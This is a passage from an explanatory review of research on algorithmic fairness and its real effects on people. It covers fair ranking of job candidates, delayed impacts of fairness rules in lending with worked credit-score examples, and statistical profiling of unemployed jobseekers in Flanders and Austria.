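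Neither condition requires equal impacts. Ana gets twice as much impact as Ben, but he doesn't envy her, because the hotel would seldom want him. The method takes that low relevance as given, so the ranking would count as envy-free even if the hotel's score for Ben were low because of prejudice.

Saito and Joachims choose the ranking that maximises the product of all the candidates' impacts, a quantity economists call Nash social welfare. If any candidate has no impact, the product is zero. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so raising one person's impact from 0.2 to 0.4 counts for as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.8. Computers can solve the problem efficiently. In the example, the best solution gives each candidate one employer.

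When only the top place matters, the solution always satisfies both conditions. When several places matter, it satisfies them approximately, if every candidate has enough other candidates who are similarly relevant to each employer. The solution is also always Pareto optimal, meaning no other ranking would help one candidate without hurting another.

The exposure rule can fail much worse than it does for Ben. Saito and Joachims construct a market with equal numbers of employers and candidates, in which all employers agree on who is best. Their formulas imply that with 100 of each, the least relevant candidate gets less than 4% of the impact that a random order would give. That candidate would get at least 50 times as much impact from the top candidate's places in the rankings as from their own.

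They also ran simulations with 100 employers and 50 candidates, in which only the first five places got exposure, and varied how strongly relevance was concentrated on a few popular candidates. At the highest concentration, ranking by relevance made 80% of candidates lose more than a tenth of the impact they would have had in a random order, compared with 40% under the exposure rule. Maximising the product caused no such losses and left almost no envy, but it showed employers less relevant candidates. A compromise that gives more weight to candidates with more merit produced at least 40% less envy than the exposure rule, while reducing relevance for employers by at most about 4%.

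These gains depend on employers wanting different people. If every employer valued the candidates in the same proportions, one person could get more impact than under a random order only if someone else got less. Maximising the product would then give everyone exactly what a random order gives them. The simulations did not include this case. Even at the highest concentration, 30% of candidates appealed most to the employers who valued the others least.

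Adding random errors to the relevance scores in the simulations had little effect on fairness, but a biased system would underrate the same people repeatedly. Another test used two public datasets for automatic labelling, with labels standing in for candidates. No employer took part in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether people respond to rankings as the position-based model assumes.

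### Do fairer rankings change who gets chosen?

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) recruited 1,079 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten candidates, for moving assistance, event staffing and shopping, and chose four people from each list in order of preference. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Every list had seven men and three women, and the researchers chose lists with most of the women in the bottom half.

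They randomly assigned participants to see TaskRabbit's order, a random order or a fair order. The fair order came from Det-Greedy, an algorithm that keeps each group's share of the top places close to a target, no matter how many places are counted. Setting the target at 42% women, their share on TaskRabbit, moved the women to second, fourth and sixth place.

| Women's share of choices (%) | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order |
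|---|---|---|---|
| Moving: first choice | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| Moving: all four choices | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Events: first choice | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| Events: all four choices | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping: first choice | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Shopping: all four choices | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

If exposure at rank k is 1/k, the fair order raised women's share of exposure from about 14% to 31%. Their share of first choices rose from an average of 16% to 28%, but their share of all four choices rose only from 27% to 31%. With ten candidates on one page and four to choose, participants could find the women even near the bottom. The reordering would therefore matter most when an employer wants only one person.

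The effect also depended on the candidates' profiles. Most of the increase in women's share of first choices for moving jobs came from one set of candidates, where it rose from 25% to 61%. In that set, the fair order moved the candidate with the most completed tasks, a woman, from sixth place to second. In another set, where the men had much more experience, women's share rose only from 5% to 12%.

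Some participants saw the same lists with the genders swapped, so that three men had the women's profiles and ranks. Under the fair order, the men got 30.9% of all choices for moving jobs, compared with 28.5% for the women. For events and shopping, the men got about four or five percentage points less than the women had. Men and women with the same profile and rank were therefore chosen at different rates, which a model based only on rank and relevance would not capture.

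Participants also had their own ideas about fairness. In a sample of 100 written explanations, about one in eight described trying to balance the genders. Some participants favoured one gender for one job and the other for the next.

### Equal exposure, unequal shortlists

In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on ethnicity with 142 online workers in Europe. They use "outcomes" to mean shortlisting, which is still a decision. Participants filled shortlists for ten jobs from lists of 10 or 20 invented candidates, producing more than 10,000 individual results. Half the candidates had European names and half had non-European names, and the researchers designed the two groups to be equally suitable.

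Ranking candidates by suitability gave Europeans and non-Europeans almost equal exposure, but non-Europeans were still about 12% less likely on average to make the shortlist. The gap grew to 22% when the ranking put mostly Europeans at the top. It shrank to 1% when mostly non-Europeans were at the top, but even that didn't give them an advantage.

The asymmetry was greatest in the conditions where participants relied most on rank. The gap there was 41% when Europeans were mostly at the top and still 2% when non-Europeans were, so non-Europeans needed much more than equal exposure to get equal treatment. Fabris and colleagues suggest that people pay attention only to candidates who seem promising enough, and that a low rank and signs of foreignness both make a candidate seem less promising.

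A foreign name alone made little difference. Non-European candidates with local education and work experience made the shortlist 18% of the time, compared with 17% for Europeans and 12% for recent migrants. The migrants' profiles listed foreign employers and universities, and described their experience in less common terms. The wording probably explains part of the gap, because people who rated the profiles without seeing names or organisations also scored recent migrants slightly lower.

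The value of a high place varied as well. Candidates from the bottom half of the list took 31% of shortlist places when the applicants were similar and 18% when they differed widely. Some of that difference may reflect merit, since the lower-ranked candidates in a varied group were less suitable. Page design also had an effect, with the bottom half taking 27% of places when full profiles were visible and 22% when participants had to click to see them. A single exposure function for all jobs and websites would not capture this variation.

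Participants behaved much the same whether or not they were told that an AI had selected the list. Explicit recommendations seem to have more influence. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs with help from a simulated AI. The trade publication HR Dive reports that people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. Their choices matched the bias of a moderately biased AI, whichever group it favoured, and were only slightly less biased than the recommendations of a severely biased one.

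### Recruiters at work

Professional recruiters may look further down a list than the people in these experiments. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex between April 2023 and July 2025. On average, recruiters viewed 106 CVs and contacted 23 people per job. They first saw a recommender's list of 100 candidates, which they could use or skip before doing their own search.

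Kaya and Bogers calculated the impact ratio for women relative to men, counting everyone with a CV online. If recruiters had contacted the candidates at the top of the recommended list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list, and 0.85 when they used it and then searched for more people. The search results hid names, photos and gender, but Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may still have been aiming for more diverse shortlists, consciously or not. Recruiters also chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the jobs rather than the list.

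A platform's fairness algorithm may also fail to equalise exposure near the top of the results, where it matters most. LinkedIn announced in 2019 that it was using Det-Greedy in its search tool for recruiters. Behzad, Devic and colleagues tested the tool in early 2025 for *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), using a basic recruiter account and guessing gender from first names. In nearly every search for a specific position, women's share of the first 25 places was lower than their share of all the results. The gap had mostly disappeared by about the 75th place.

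When Behzad and colleagues repeated searches over five days, women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 or 50. The researchers could not tell whether candidates dropped out because the ranking had changed or because they had found jobs. Higher turnover among women means less exposure, but it could conceivably reflect a better later outcome.

### What a view is worth

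For an average job at Jobindex, 106 views led to 23 contacts, of which only three or four got a positive reply from the candidate. Jobindex does not find out whether any of these candidates got the job.

Saito and Joachims's calculations measure impact only up to the first of these steps. Ben's 0.4 means a 40% chance that an employer who finds him relevant will see him, not that he will get a job, and it doesn't include the wage or what he would have earned otherwise. The method handles one kind of displacement, because two candidates cannot hold the same place in a ranking. But like the Salary Difference, it does not account for how many people an employer can hire.

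The general formula could include these things, since v can be any value the analyst can estimate. The choice of v can change whether a ranking is envy-free. Suppose a relevant view from the hotel is worth twice as much as one from the café, because the hotel pays better. Ben's place at the café is still worth 0.4 to him, but Ana's place at the hotel would now be worth 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to him. He would prefer her place, so the ranking would no longer be envy-free.

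## Lending: when a favourable decision can harm the person who receives it

Approving a loan can harm the borrower, whereas ranking a job candidate highly rarely harms the candidate. A borrower's credit score rises if they repay the loan and falls if they default. A lender that approves more people from a disadvantaged group may therefore leave the group worse off.

Lending became the standard model for this problem largely because lenders base their decisions on a single number, the credit score, which then changes with the results of those decisions. Public data also exist, because a 2007 US Federal Reserve report included credit scores and repayment records by race. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used these data to ask whether common fairness rules help the groups they are meant to protect. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) calls this some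 of the earliest technical work on fairness over time, and most later papers on the subject start from the same model.

### One borrower's break-even point

In the model, each applicant has a score x, and ρ(x) is the probability that someone with that score would repay a loan. Repaying changes the score by c₊ points and defaulting changes it by c₋ points, which is a negative number. The expected change from getting a loan is

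Δ(x) = c₊ · ρ(x) + c₋ · (1 − ρ(x))

Liu and colleagues assume that a borrower's credit score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying can therefore expect to gain 0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 150 = 30 points, while one with a 60% chance can expect to lose 15. The expected change is zero when the repayment probability ρ is two-thirds, since 75ρ then equals 150(1 − ρ). Rejection leaves the score unchanged in this model, so anyone below two-thirds can expect a higher score without the loan.

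The bank also has a break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is always higher than the borrower's, since a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but gains only the interest. Under this assumption, a bank that aims only to maximise profit never lowers a group's average score.

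Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, name two groups of people whose interests conflict with the bank's. "Investment candidates", here those with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, would gain from a loan on average but cost the bank money. "Extractive candidates" would make money for the bank while their own scores fell. The assumption that banks are stricter rules out this second group, but it could exist if, for instance, fees were high enough to cover frequent defaults.

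### How much lending is too much

To get the effect on a group, Liu and colleagues add up the expected changes for everyone who gets a loan:

Change in the group's average score = Σ over scores x of π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the share of those people the bank approves. This is the general formula for impact, with the credit score as the later outcome and no lending as the comparison policy.

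Suppose a disadvantaged group, A, divides into five equal bands, whose members have a 90%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 20% chance of repaying. The bank lends to the safest band first and works down.

| Share of group A approved | Repayment chance in the last band added | Expected score change for that band | Change in the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
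| 60% | 60% | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 40% | −60.0 | −3.0 |
| 100% | 20% | −105.0 | −24.0 |

Plotting the last column against the selection rate gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. It rises as long as the next borrower has more than a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls.

A bank that maximises profit without regard to fairness, and needs an 80% chance of repayment, would approve only the top 20% of the group. This would raise the group's average score by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues compare other approval rates with this result. Approving between 20% and 50% would raise the average by more, which they call relative improvement. Above 50%, the group would gain less than it would from the profit-maximising bank, which they call relative harm. Above 75%, the average score would fall, which is active harm. Lending too little can also cause relative harm.

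### The same rule can help or harm

Now suppose the bank must satisfy demographic parity, approving the same share of both groups, and otherwise maximises profit. The five bands of the other group, B, have repayment chances of 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 50%, so without the parity rule the bank would approve 80% of group B. To choose a single approval rate for both groups, it has to weigh the profit from approving more of group B against the losses from approving more of group A, and the result depends on how many people are in each group.

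Equal opportunity would instead require that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups.

| Group A's share of all applicants | A's selection rate under demographic parity | Change in A's average score | A's selection rate under equal opportunity | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | +12.0 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 25% | 60% | +9.0 | 60% | +9.0 |
| 10% | 80% | −3.0 | 73% | +1.0 |

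Demographic parity gives group A the best possible result when it makes up half the applicants, but actively harms it when it makes up a tenth, because the bank would then rather lose money on a few bad loans to group A than turn away many good customers in group B.

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, no change or decline. Equal opportunity is often more cautious, but they found cases in which it causes harm and demographic parity doesn't. Equal opportunity can even make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness rule. This happens when the group's reliable borrowers are concentrated at the top of its score range, so they already get loans at a higher rate than the other group's reliable borrowers. Demographic parity never reduces lending to the disadvantaged group if that group starts with the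 lower selection rate.

The case for fairness rules is stronger when a bank underestimates a group's scores. The bank then lends the group too little, so a rule can increase lending further before it starts to harm the group.

### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They compared white and Black people and set Black people's share of the population at 18%. They then calculated how each group's average score would change under the three lending policies.

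When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity had similar effects on that average, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the policies lowered the average. The bank then needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even on a loan, so it approves fewer white applicants, and demographic parity can match their selection rate with fewer risky loans to Black applicants.

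If a lender knows how loans affect scores, it doesn't need either rule. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on how much profit the lender gives up. In the example above, a lender with a high enough limit would approve 40% of group A whatever the group's size.

### What a loan is worth to the borrower

A credit score reflects only some of a loan's effects on the borrower. The utilities that Gupta and colleagues assign to decision subjects can cover more of them. Their values for lending are as follows.

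| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0 | −1 |
| Approved | −5 | +10 |

For someone with repayment probability p, approval has an expected utility of 10p − 5(1 − p) and rejection has an expected utility of −p, so approval is better whenever p is above 5/16, or about 31%. On the credit-score measure, the break-even point was 67%. Someone with a 50% chance of repaying would lose 37.5 points from a loan on average, but would be 3 units of utility better off than if the bank had refused. A policy that approved many such people would therefore cause active harm as measured by credit scores, even though it raised their expected utility.

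Gupta and colleagues took their numbers from earlier work and do not claim they are the right ones. They use these numbers to compare lending policies on the German credit dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 loan applications, with women and men as the groups. For each policy, they calculate the bank's expected profit and each group's average utility.

The cost of fairness depended heavily on the standard used. With a separate approval rule for each group, the bank could do well on the Rawlsian standard, which measures the worse-off group's utility, while keeping about 98% of its maximum profit. It kept less than 75% when it met the egalitarian standard, which requires the gap between the groups to be zero. A bank can meet the Rawlsian standard by improving the worse-off group's terms without changing the other group's. To close the gap completely, it may also have to turn away good customers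 from the better-off group, which reduces profit and helps nobody directly.

Gupta and colleagues also calculated the utility, to the bank and to applicants, of the policies with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity. These policies covered only a small part of the available range, and others were often better for both sides. A regulator who asked for equal opportunity would never see those alternatives.

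Under some of the alternatives, a bank would approve people near the cut-off with a probability that rises with their score, instead of accepting everyone just above it and nobody just below. This gave the bank more ways to trade profit against equality, but the benefit didn't always carry over to new data. With one rule for both groups, a measure of the range of good trade-offs rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on the applications used to design the policies, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 on the applications held back for testing.

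Valuing decisions by their effects can also lead to uncomfortable recommendations. *Fairness vs Performance* proves that the best available trade-off between a decision-maker's interests and fairness sometimes requires choosing people over others in the same group who are more likely to succeed. Critics call this cherry-picking. The mathematics is correct, but a rejected applicant with the better record would have good reason to object.

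### When fairer lending also pays the lender

Gupta and colleagues evaluate each policy on a fixed set of applicants, although loans change who applies next time. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether fairness still costs the lender anything once applicants come back with new scores. They consider a lender that minimises

(1 − λ) · its own loss + λ · unfairness

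where λ is the weight it gives to fairness. Unfairness in their main analysis is either the rejection rate of the worse-off group, which is the Rawlsian version, or the gap between the two groups' rejection rates, which is the egalitarian one.

An applicant is at the lender's break-even point when the lender expects to make nothing on the loan. If a default costs 5 and a repaid loan earns 1, that point is a repayment probability of five-sixths, or about 83%. If repaying would raise this applicant's probability to 90%, the next loan would earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. Approving the applicant now therefore adds 0.83 × 0.4 ≈ 0.33 in expected later profit. Rejecting the applicant adds nothing, because a rejected applicant who was at or below the break-even point stays there.

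Lenders that consider only today's applicants miss this gain. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under the Rawlsian standard, giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake whenever approving a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point makes that person, on average, a better prospect for the lender than rejecting them would. Some fairer policy is then at least as good for both sides and better for one. If the lender cares only about profit on the loans it makes, the condition holds whenever repaying improves a borrower's score.

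The egalitarian standard has two further conditions, because a lender can satisfy it by rejecting more people from the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group must gain more than the advantaged group loses, and it must not overtake the advantaged group.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the same credit data as Liu and colleagues. Applicants lost 150 points if they defaulted and 50 if they were rejected. The lender's most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was a score of about 655. The table shows how much weight on fairness was needed, under the Rawlsian standard, to reach a policy where no fairer alternative was better for both sides.

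| Points gained by repaying | Minimum sensible weight on fairness | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases, but under the egalitarian standard it rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4. White applicants were 88% of the total, so losing some of their business outweighed the gains from lending to more Black applicants, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

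These results make the fairer policies look somewhat better than they are, because the comparison counts the lender's losses only when applicants return and omits its losses on their first loans. The omission hardly matters for applicants near the break-even point, whose first loans cost the lender almost nothing, but it matters more for a cut-off 75 points lower.

Jabbari and Wang reach a similar conclusion over many rounds of lending. They calculate how much profit a lender must give up to make the groups' average scores end up close together. In a single round, the lender may have to give up nearly all its profit, even when the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the cost is low if the lender follows an investment policy, which gives priority to people whose scores are likely to rise. An assessment that stops after one round would therefore greatly overstate the cost of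 fairness.

Over long periods, it is harder to tell what the lender is responsible for, because differences between groups can also grow for other reasons. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure how much each group's qualifications improve over the whole period and divide the gap between groups into three parts: the direct effect of the decisions, their delayed effect through people's later circumstances, and the effect of the environment alone. They separate these parts by comparing the policy with a hypothetical one that rejects everybody.

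### When decline looks like progress

Decisions that change people also change how accurate the decision-maker appears to be. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on predictions that affect what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges higher interest to people it considers risky. The higher payments make them more likely to default, which makes the bank's prediction look more accurate.

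Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender can gain while its borrowers lose. Suppose a lender measures accuracy by counting one error for each loan that ends in default and one for each rejected applicant who would have repaid. It has 100 applicants, each with a 50% chance of repaying. Repaying doesn't improve their prospects, but defaulting reduces their chance of repaying a later loan to 20%.

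If the lender rejects all 100 applicants now and again when they reapply, it can expect to make 50 errors the second time. If it approves them now, about 50 default. When those 50 reapply, the lender rejects them and makes only 10 errors, since few of them would have repaid. The other 50 are as hard to predict as before and add 25 errors. The total falls from 50 to 35 only because half the applicants are worse off.

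The simulation with real credit scores gave the same result. When scores could fall after a default but never rise, putting more weight on fairness lowered the rejection rate of Black applicants and improved the lender's accuracy, even as Black applicants became less likely to repay. A lender that measured profit on its loans, with no penalty for rejecting good borrowers, saw no such improvement.

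Valdrighi and colleagues show that a stricter lender can also score better on fairness measures such as equal opportunity, even when its strictness harms applicants. If rejection damages people's prospects more than default does, some qualified people who are rejected soon stop being qualified, and their rejections no longer count as mistakes under that measure.

### How much rests on assumption

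None of these studies followed borrowers to see how a loan affected them. The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions, and the results are sensitive to them. Valdrighi and colleagues tried three different gains. If rejection doesn't change a borrower's credit score, those gains mean that a borrower needs an 80%, 67% or 50% chance of repaying to break even. Lending to people with a 60% chance of repaying would harm them in the first two cases and help them in the third.

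The repayment probabilities come from real records, not an experiment. In the 2003 data, people counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. The records therefore show how often people with a given score fell this far behind, but not how often a new loan would have caused it. Some would have fallen behind anyway, and others might have coped until they took on another debt.

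The credit score is also an odd measure of welfare. *The Long Arc of Fairness* points out that Liu and colleagues use it as a proxy for financial well-being, but lenders designed it to predict repayment. In Kasy and Abebe's terms, it measures merit rather than the outcome that matters to the borrower. For example, a loan that pays for a car may get someone to work even if a missed payment later lowers their score.

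A group's average can also hide losses among its members. In the example above, approving 60% of group A raises its average score by 9 points, but people in the third band lose an expected 15 points each. Liu and colleagues name variation within groups as a subject for further work.

Using measured effects can reduce the guesswork. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that attaches a measure of delayed impact to each person in the data, based on the model in use at the time, and then looks for the most accurate new model that meets limits on that impact. This replaces an assumed formula with evidence, although the evidence comes from the old model's decisions. Researchers can also estimate effects from administrative records, as some have done for unemployed people.

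The broader finding, that fairness at one moment may not last, does not depend on a particular set of numbers. Valdrighi and colleagues cite work, including simulation studies by D'Amour and colleagues (2020), showing that policies that look fair on fixed data may become unfair or harm people over time. These results still come from models, so they are stronger evidence that this could happen than that it does.

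### From loans to jobs

Loans and jobs differ mainly in what happens to the people who are turned down. A refused loan leaves the applicant's credit score roughly as it was, but a rejected job applicant may spend more months out of work. Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that such harm can be included by adding each rejected person's expected change to the group's total, alongside the changes for those selected.

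Suppose that each rejection costs 50 points, the figure that Valdrighi and colleagues used. For group A, the results become:

| Share of group A selected | Change in average if rejection costs nothing | Change in average if rejection costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | −29.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 | −18.0 |
| 60% | +9.0 | −11.0 |
| 80% | −3.0 | −13.0 |
| 100% | −24.0 | −24.0 |

If rejection also harms applicants, the best selection rate rises from 40% to 60%, and an individual is better off selected if their chance of success is above 44%, rather than 67%. Demographic parity led the bank to select 80% of group A when the group was a tenth of all applicants, and this was worse for the group than profit maximisation when rejection was harmless. Once the harm of rejection is counted, selecting 80% is much better for the group than selecting 20%. Liu and colleagues' results carry over to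 this version only if profit maximisation leaves the group no worse off, but here it leaves the group worse off.

A job offer can harm the person who accepts it, for instance if they leave a secure job for one that doesn't work out. Gupta and colleagues allow for this in a hiring example with invented data, where a good match is worth 8 to the candidate and a bad match −4. Yet they value every rejection at zero, even for a qualified candidate, despite their own point about people with few alternatives. On their figures, an offer benefits the candidate on average if the chance of a good match is above one-third. If rejection had a negative value, the required chance would be lower.

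If job offers almost always help the people who receive them, an employer can't harm a group by selecting too many of its members. The lending model's best-known warning, that over-generous fairness rules can harm the people they favour, is therefore of little relevance to hiring. Employers also have a limited number of posts, so hiring one person can displace another. The lending models leave this out because they assume that a bank can approve as many people as it likes and they treat each loan separately.

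The argument that fairness can pay for itself is also weaker in hiring. In Valdrighi and colleagues' model, the lender that takes a chance on someone also profits when that person returns with a better score. An employer that takes a chance on JS gives her experience that will strengthen her next application, but she may well send that application to another firm, so the first employer has less reason to count the benefit.

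The warning about accuracy applies more directly to hiring. If a screening tool wrongly rejected qualified people and a year out of work eroded their skills, rejecting them again would more often look correct, and the tool's error rate would fall even though the tool had not improved.

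## Support for the unemployed: forecasting an algorithm's effect on the gender gap

The lending studies had to assume how a loan changes a credit score. Public employment services have better evidence, because they record which jobseekers went on training courses and how long each then stayed unemployed. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) uses such records from Switzerland to forecast how an algorithm for allocating courses would change the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men. In the simulations, the gap was wider when the algorithm's predictions came closer to common fairness standards.

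### Scoring the unemployed

Employment services cannot give every jobseeker a course and intensive counselling, so many use statistics to help decide who gets them. The usual method, statistical profiling, uses the records of similar people to estimate a person's chance of finding work within a certain time.

VDAB, the employment service for Flanders in Belgium, uses a model to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work within six months. Belga News Agency's *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance* lists age, work experience, past unemployment, desired occupations and language skills among the model's inputs. Of about 213,000 jobseekers, 18% had a better than even chance and 56% had a chance below 35%. VDAB (2025) was still reporting results from the model in October 2025. The Dutch benefits agency UWV predicts the chance of finding work within a year. It also asks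 jobseekers how they approach employers and whether they see more advantages than disadvantages in not working.

These predictions are often wrong. Zezulka and Genin's models classified about 64% of people correctly, which they describe as normal by international standards. Junquera and Kern (2025) found in *From rules to forests* that machine learning predicted long-term unemployment more accurately than Catalonia's rule-based system. But even with perfect predictions, employment services would still have to decide whether the people at highest risk should get support first or last.

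### Opposite uses of the score

Staff at VDAB, the Flemish employment service, use the score to contact people with the poorest prospects first. The Austrian employment service, AMS, planned to concentrate on people in the middle, because it expected people with good prospects to find work anyway and people with poor prospects to gain too little from expensive programmes.

*Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes the Austrian system, known as AMAS, which divided jobseekers into three groups by their chance of getting work without a subsidy.

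| Group | Who belongs to it | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least a 66% chance of three months' work in the next seven months | Very little |
| Medium | Everyone else | Intensive counselling and the full range of programmes |
| Low | Less than a 25% chance of six months' work in the next two years | Mainly low-cost counselling from an outside provider |

To calculate these chances, AMAS sorted past clients into many small categories by thirteen characteristics, including gender, age, nationality, education, health and childcare duties. A new client's chance was the share of past clients in the same category who had found work. AMAS also followed some fixed rules, for example that anyone with a job offer went into the high group and nobody under 25 went into the low group. Zezulka and Genin note that childcare duties counted against women but not men, so JS's children would have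 lowered her predicted chances but not their father's.

Because the two countries use the score differently, the same mistake has opposite effects. Earlier research on the Flemish model found that it wrongly predicted long unemployment more often for older people, disabled people and people of non-Belgian origin. In Flanders, this mistake moves them up the queue for help, even though a comparison of error rates would suggest that the model is unfair to them. In Austria, the same mistake could have moved them from the medium group to the low group and denied them a training course.

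*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) tested the Austrian model on young jobseekers in Vienna. The model misclassified more than 30% of them, and it tended to put women in the high group by mistake. Those women would have missed out on help because the model overestimated their job prospects. Critics had worried about the reverse, since the published formula treated being a woman as a disadvantage. When Eppel and colleagues reconstructed the groups for all of Austria, the medium group, which was due to get the most help, had the highest proportion of women. These findings don't settle whether AMAS would have widened the gender gap, because that also depends on how much the programmes help.

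AMAS never went into regular use. AMS planned to introduce it nationwide in 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020, citing a lack of legal basis and prohibited automated profiling. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 1 September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains that the court found no prohibited automated decision-making, because advisers kept full authority and could overrule the system. The data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

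As of late 2026, AMAS is legally cleared but no longer exists. AMS deleted its data and development work in autumn 2020, before the ruling, at a cost of about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The entry in Eurofound's database describes the ruling as supporting the "continued use" of AMAS, although AMS could no longer use it. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, said after the ruling that the service would not revive the project.

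### Forecasting the gap before deployment

Zezulka and Genin use the term prospective fairness to mean comparing inequality in people's lives today with the inequality likely to follow once an algorithm is in use. Most fairness measures are calculated only from predictions on data from before deployment. An algorithm that satisfies such a measure may stop satisfying it as soon as anyone acts on the predictions.

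Suppose a score correctly puts the risk of long-term unemployment at 60% for a group of women and a group of men. The service then sends the women on a course that lowers their risk to 45%, but does nothing for the men. A score of 60% now corresponds to a 45% risk for the women and a 60% risk for the men. Zezulka and Genin cite a 2022 proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that this problem is general: if, before deployment, a score meets either of two standard fairness conditions based on people's actual outcomes, it will violate that condition afterwards.

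To forecast the result of a new policy, Zezulka and Genin prove that, under certain assumptions, a group's future rate of long-term unemployment is

P_after(Y = 1 | a) = Σ over x, d of P_before(Y = 1 | a, x, d) · P_before(x | a) · P_after(d | a, x)

Here Y is 1 if a person becomes long-term unemployed, a is gender, x is everything else on record about the person, and d is the programme they go to, which may be none. For each type of person and each programme, the formula multiplies three things: how often such people became long-term unemployed after that programme in the past, how common they are in the group, and how often the new policy would send them to it.

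The first two numbers come from old records and the third from the proposed policy, so the service can calculate a policy's effect before trying it. Statisticians say the future rate is identified from pre-deployment data, meaning that the data and the assumptions together determine its value.

For example, suppose all the women in a group have a 50% risk without a programme and a 40% risk with it. If 20% of them take part, the group's rate is

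0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 50% = 48%

If a new policy raises participation to 50%, the rate becomes

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 50% = 45%

The forecast of a three-point fall is correct only if the programme caused the ten-point difference in risk and will work as well for the additional women. The theorem makes these conditions precise with four assumptions, plus the mild requirement that people's recorded results are the results of the programme they actually had.

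**No hidden common causes.** The records must contain everything that influenced both the choice of programme and the person's later success. If caseworkers gave training places to people who seemed motivated in interviews, and nobody recorded this, training would look more effective than it is. Caseworkers often have information that a model lacks. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that Flemish counsellors appeared to have useful information about jobseekers' prospects that the risk score did not capture. The Swiss records reduce this problem because they include caseworkers' ratings of how employable their clients were.

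The theorem assumes that the new policy may change how often each type of person goes to each programme, but doesn't create combinations that never occurred before. If no women had ever taken a particular course, the records could not show how well it works for them. The theorem also can't forecast the effect of a completely new programme.

**Stable programme effects.** A programme must work as well for a given type of person after the change as before. A large expansion could break this assumption if the extra teachers were less experienced, or if trainees took jobs that other jobseekers would have got.

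The forecast assumes **no feedback**, meaning that the mix of people who become unemployed stays the same. Zezulka and Genin admit that this is strictly false, since a policy changes the records of people who find work and later lose it. They expect the effect to be small because far more people are in work than out of it. A recession could break several of the assumptions at once, but they do not see this as a flaw, because they want to know what the policy would change if everything else stayed the same.

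The proof starts from the fact that a group's rate is an average over types of people and the programmes they go to. If there is no feedback, the mix of people stays the same under the new policy. If there are no hidden common causes, the past results of people in a programme show how other people of the same type would have done in it. If effects are also stable, those results still apply under the new policy.

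### The Swiss simulation

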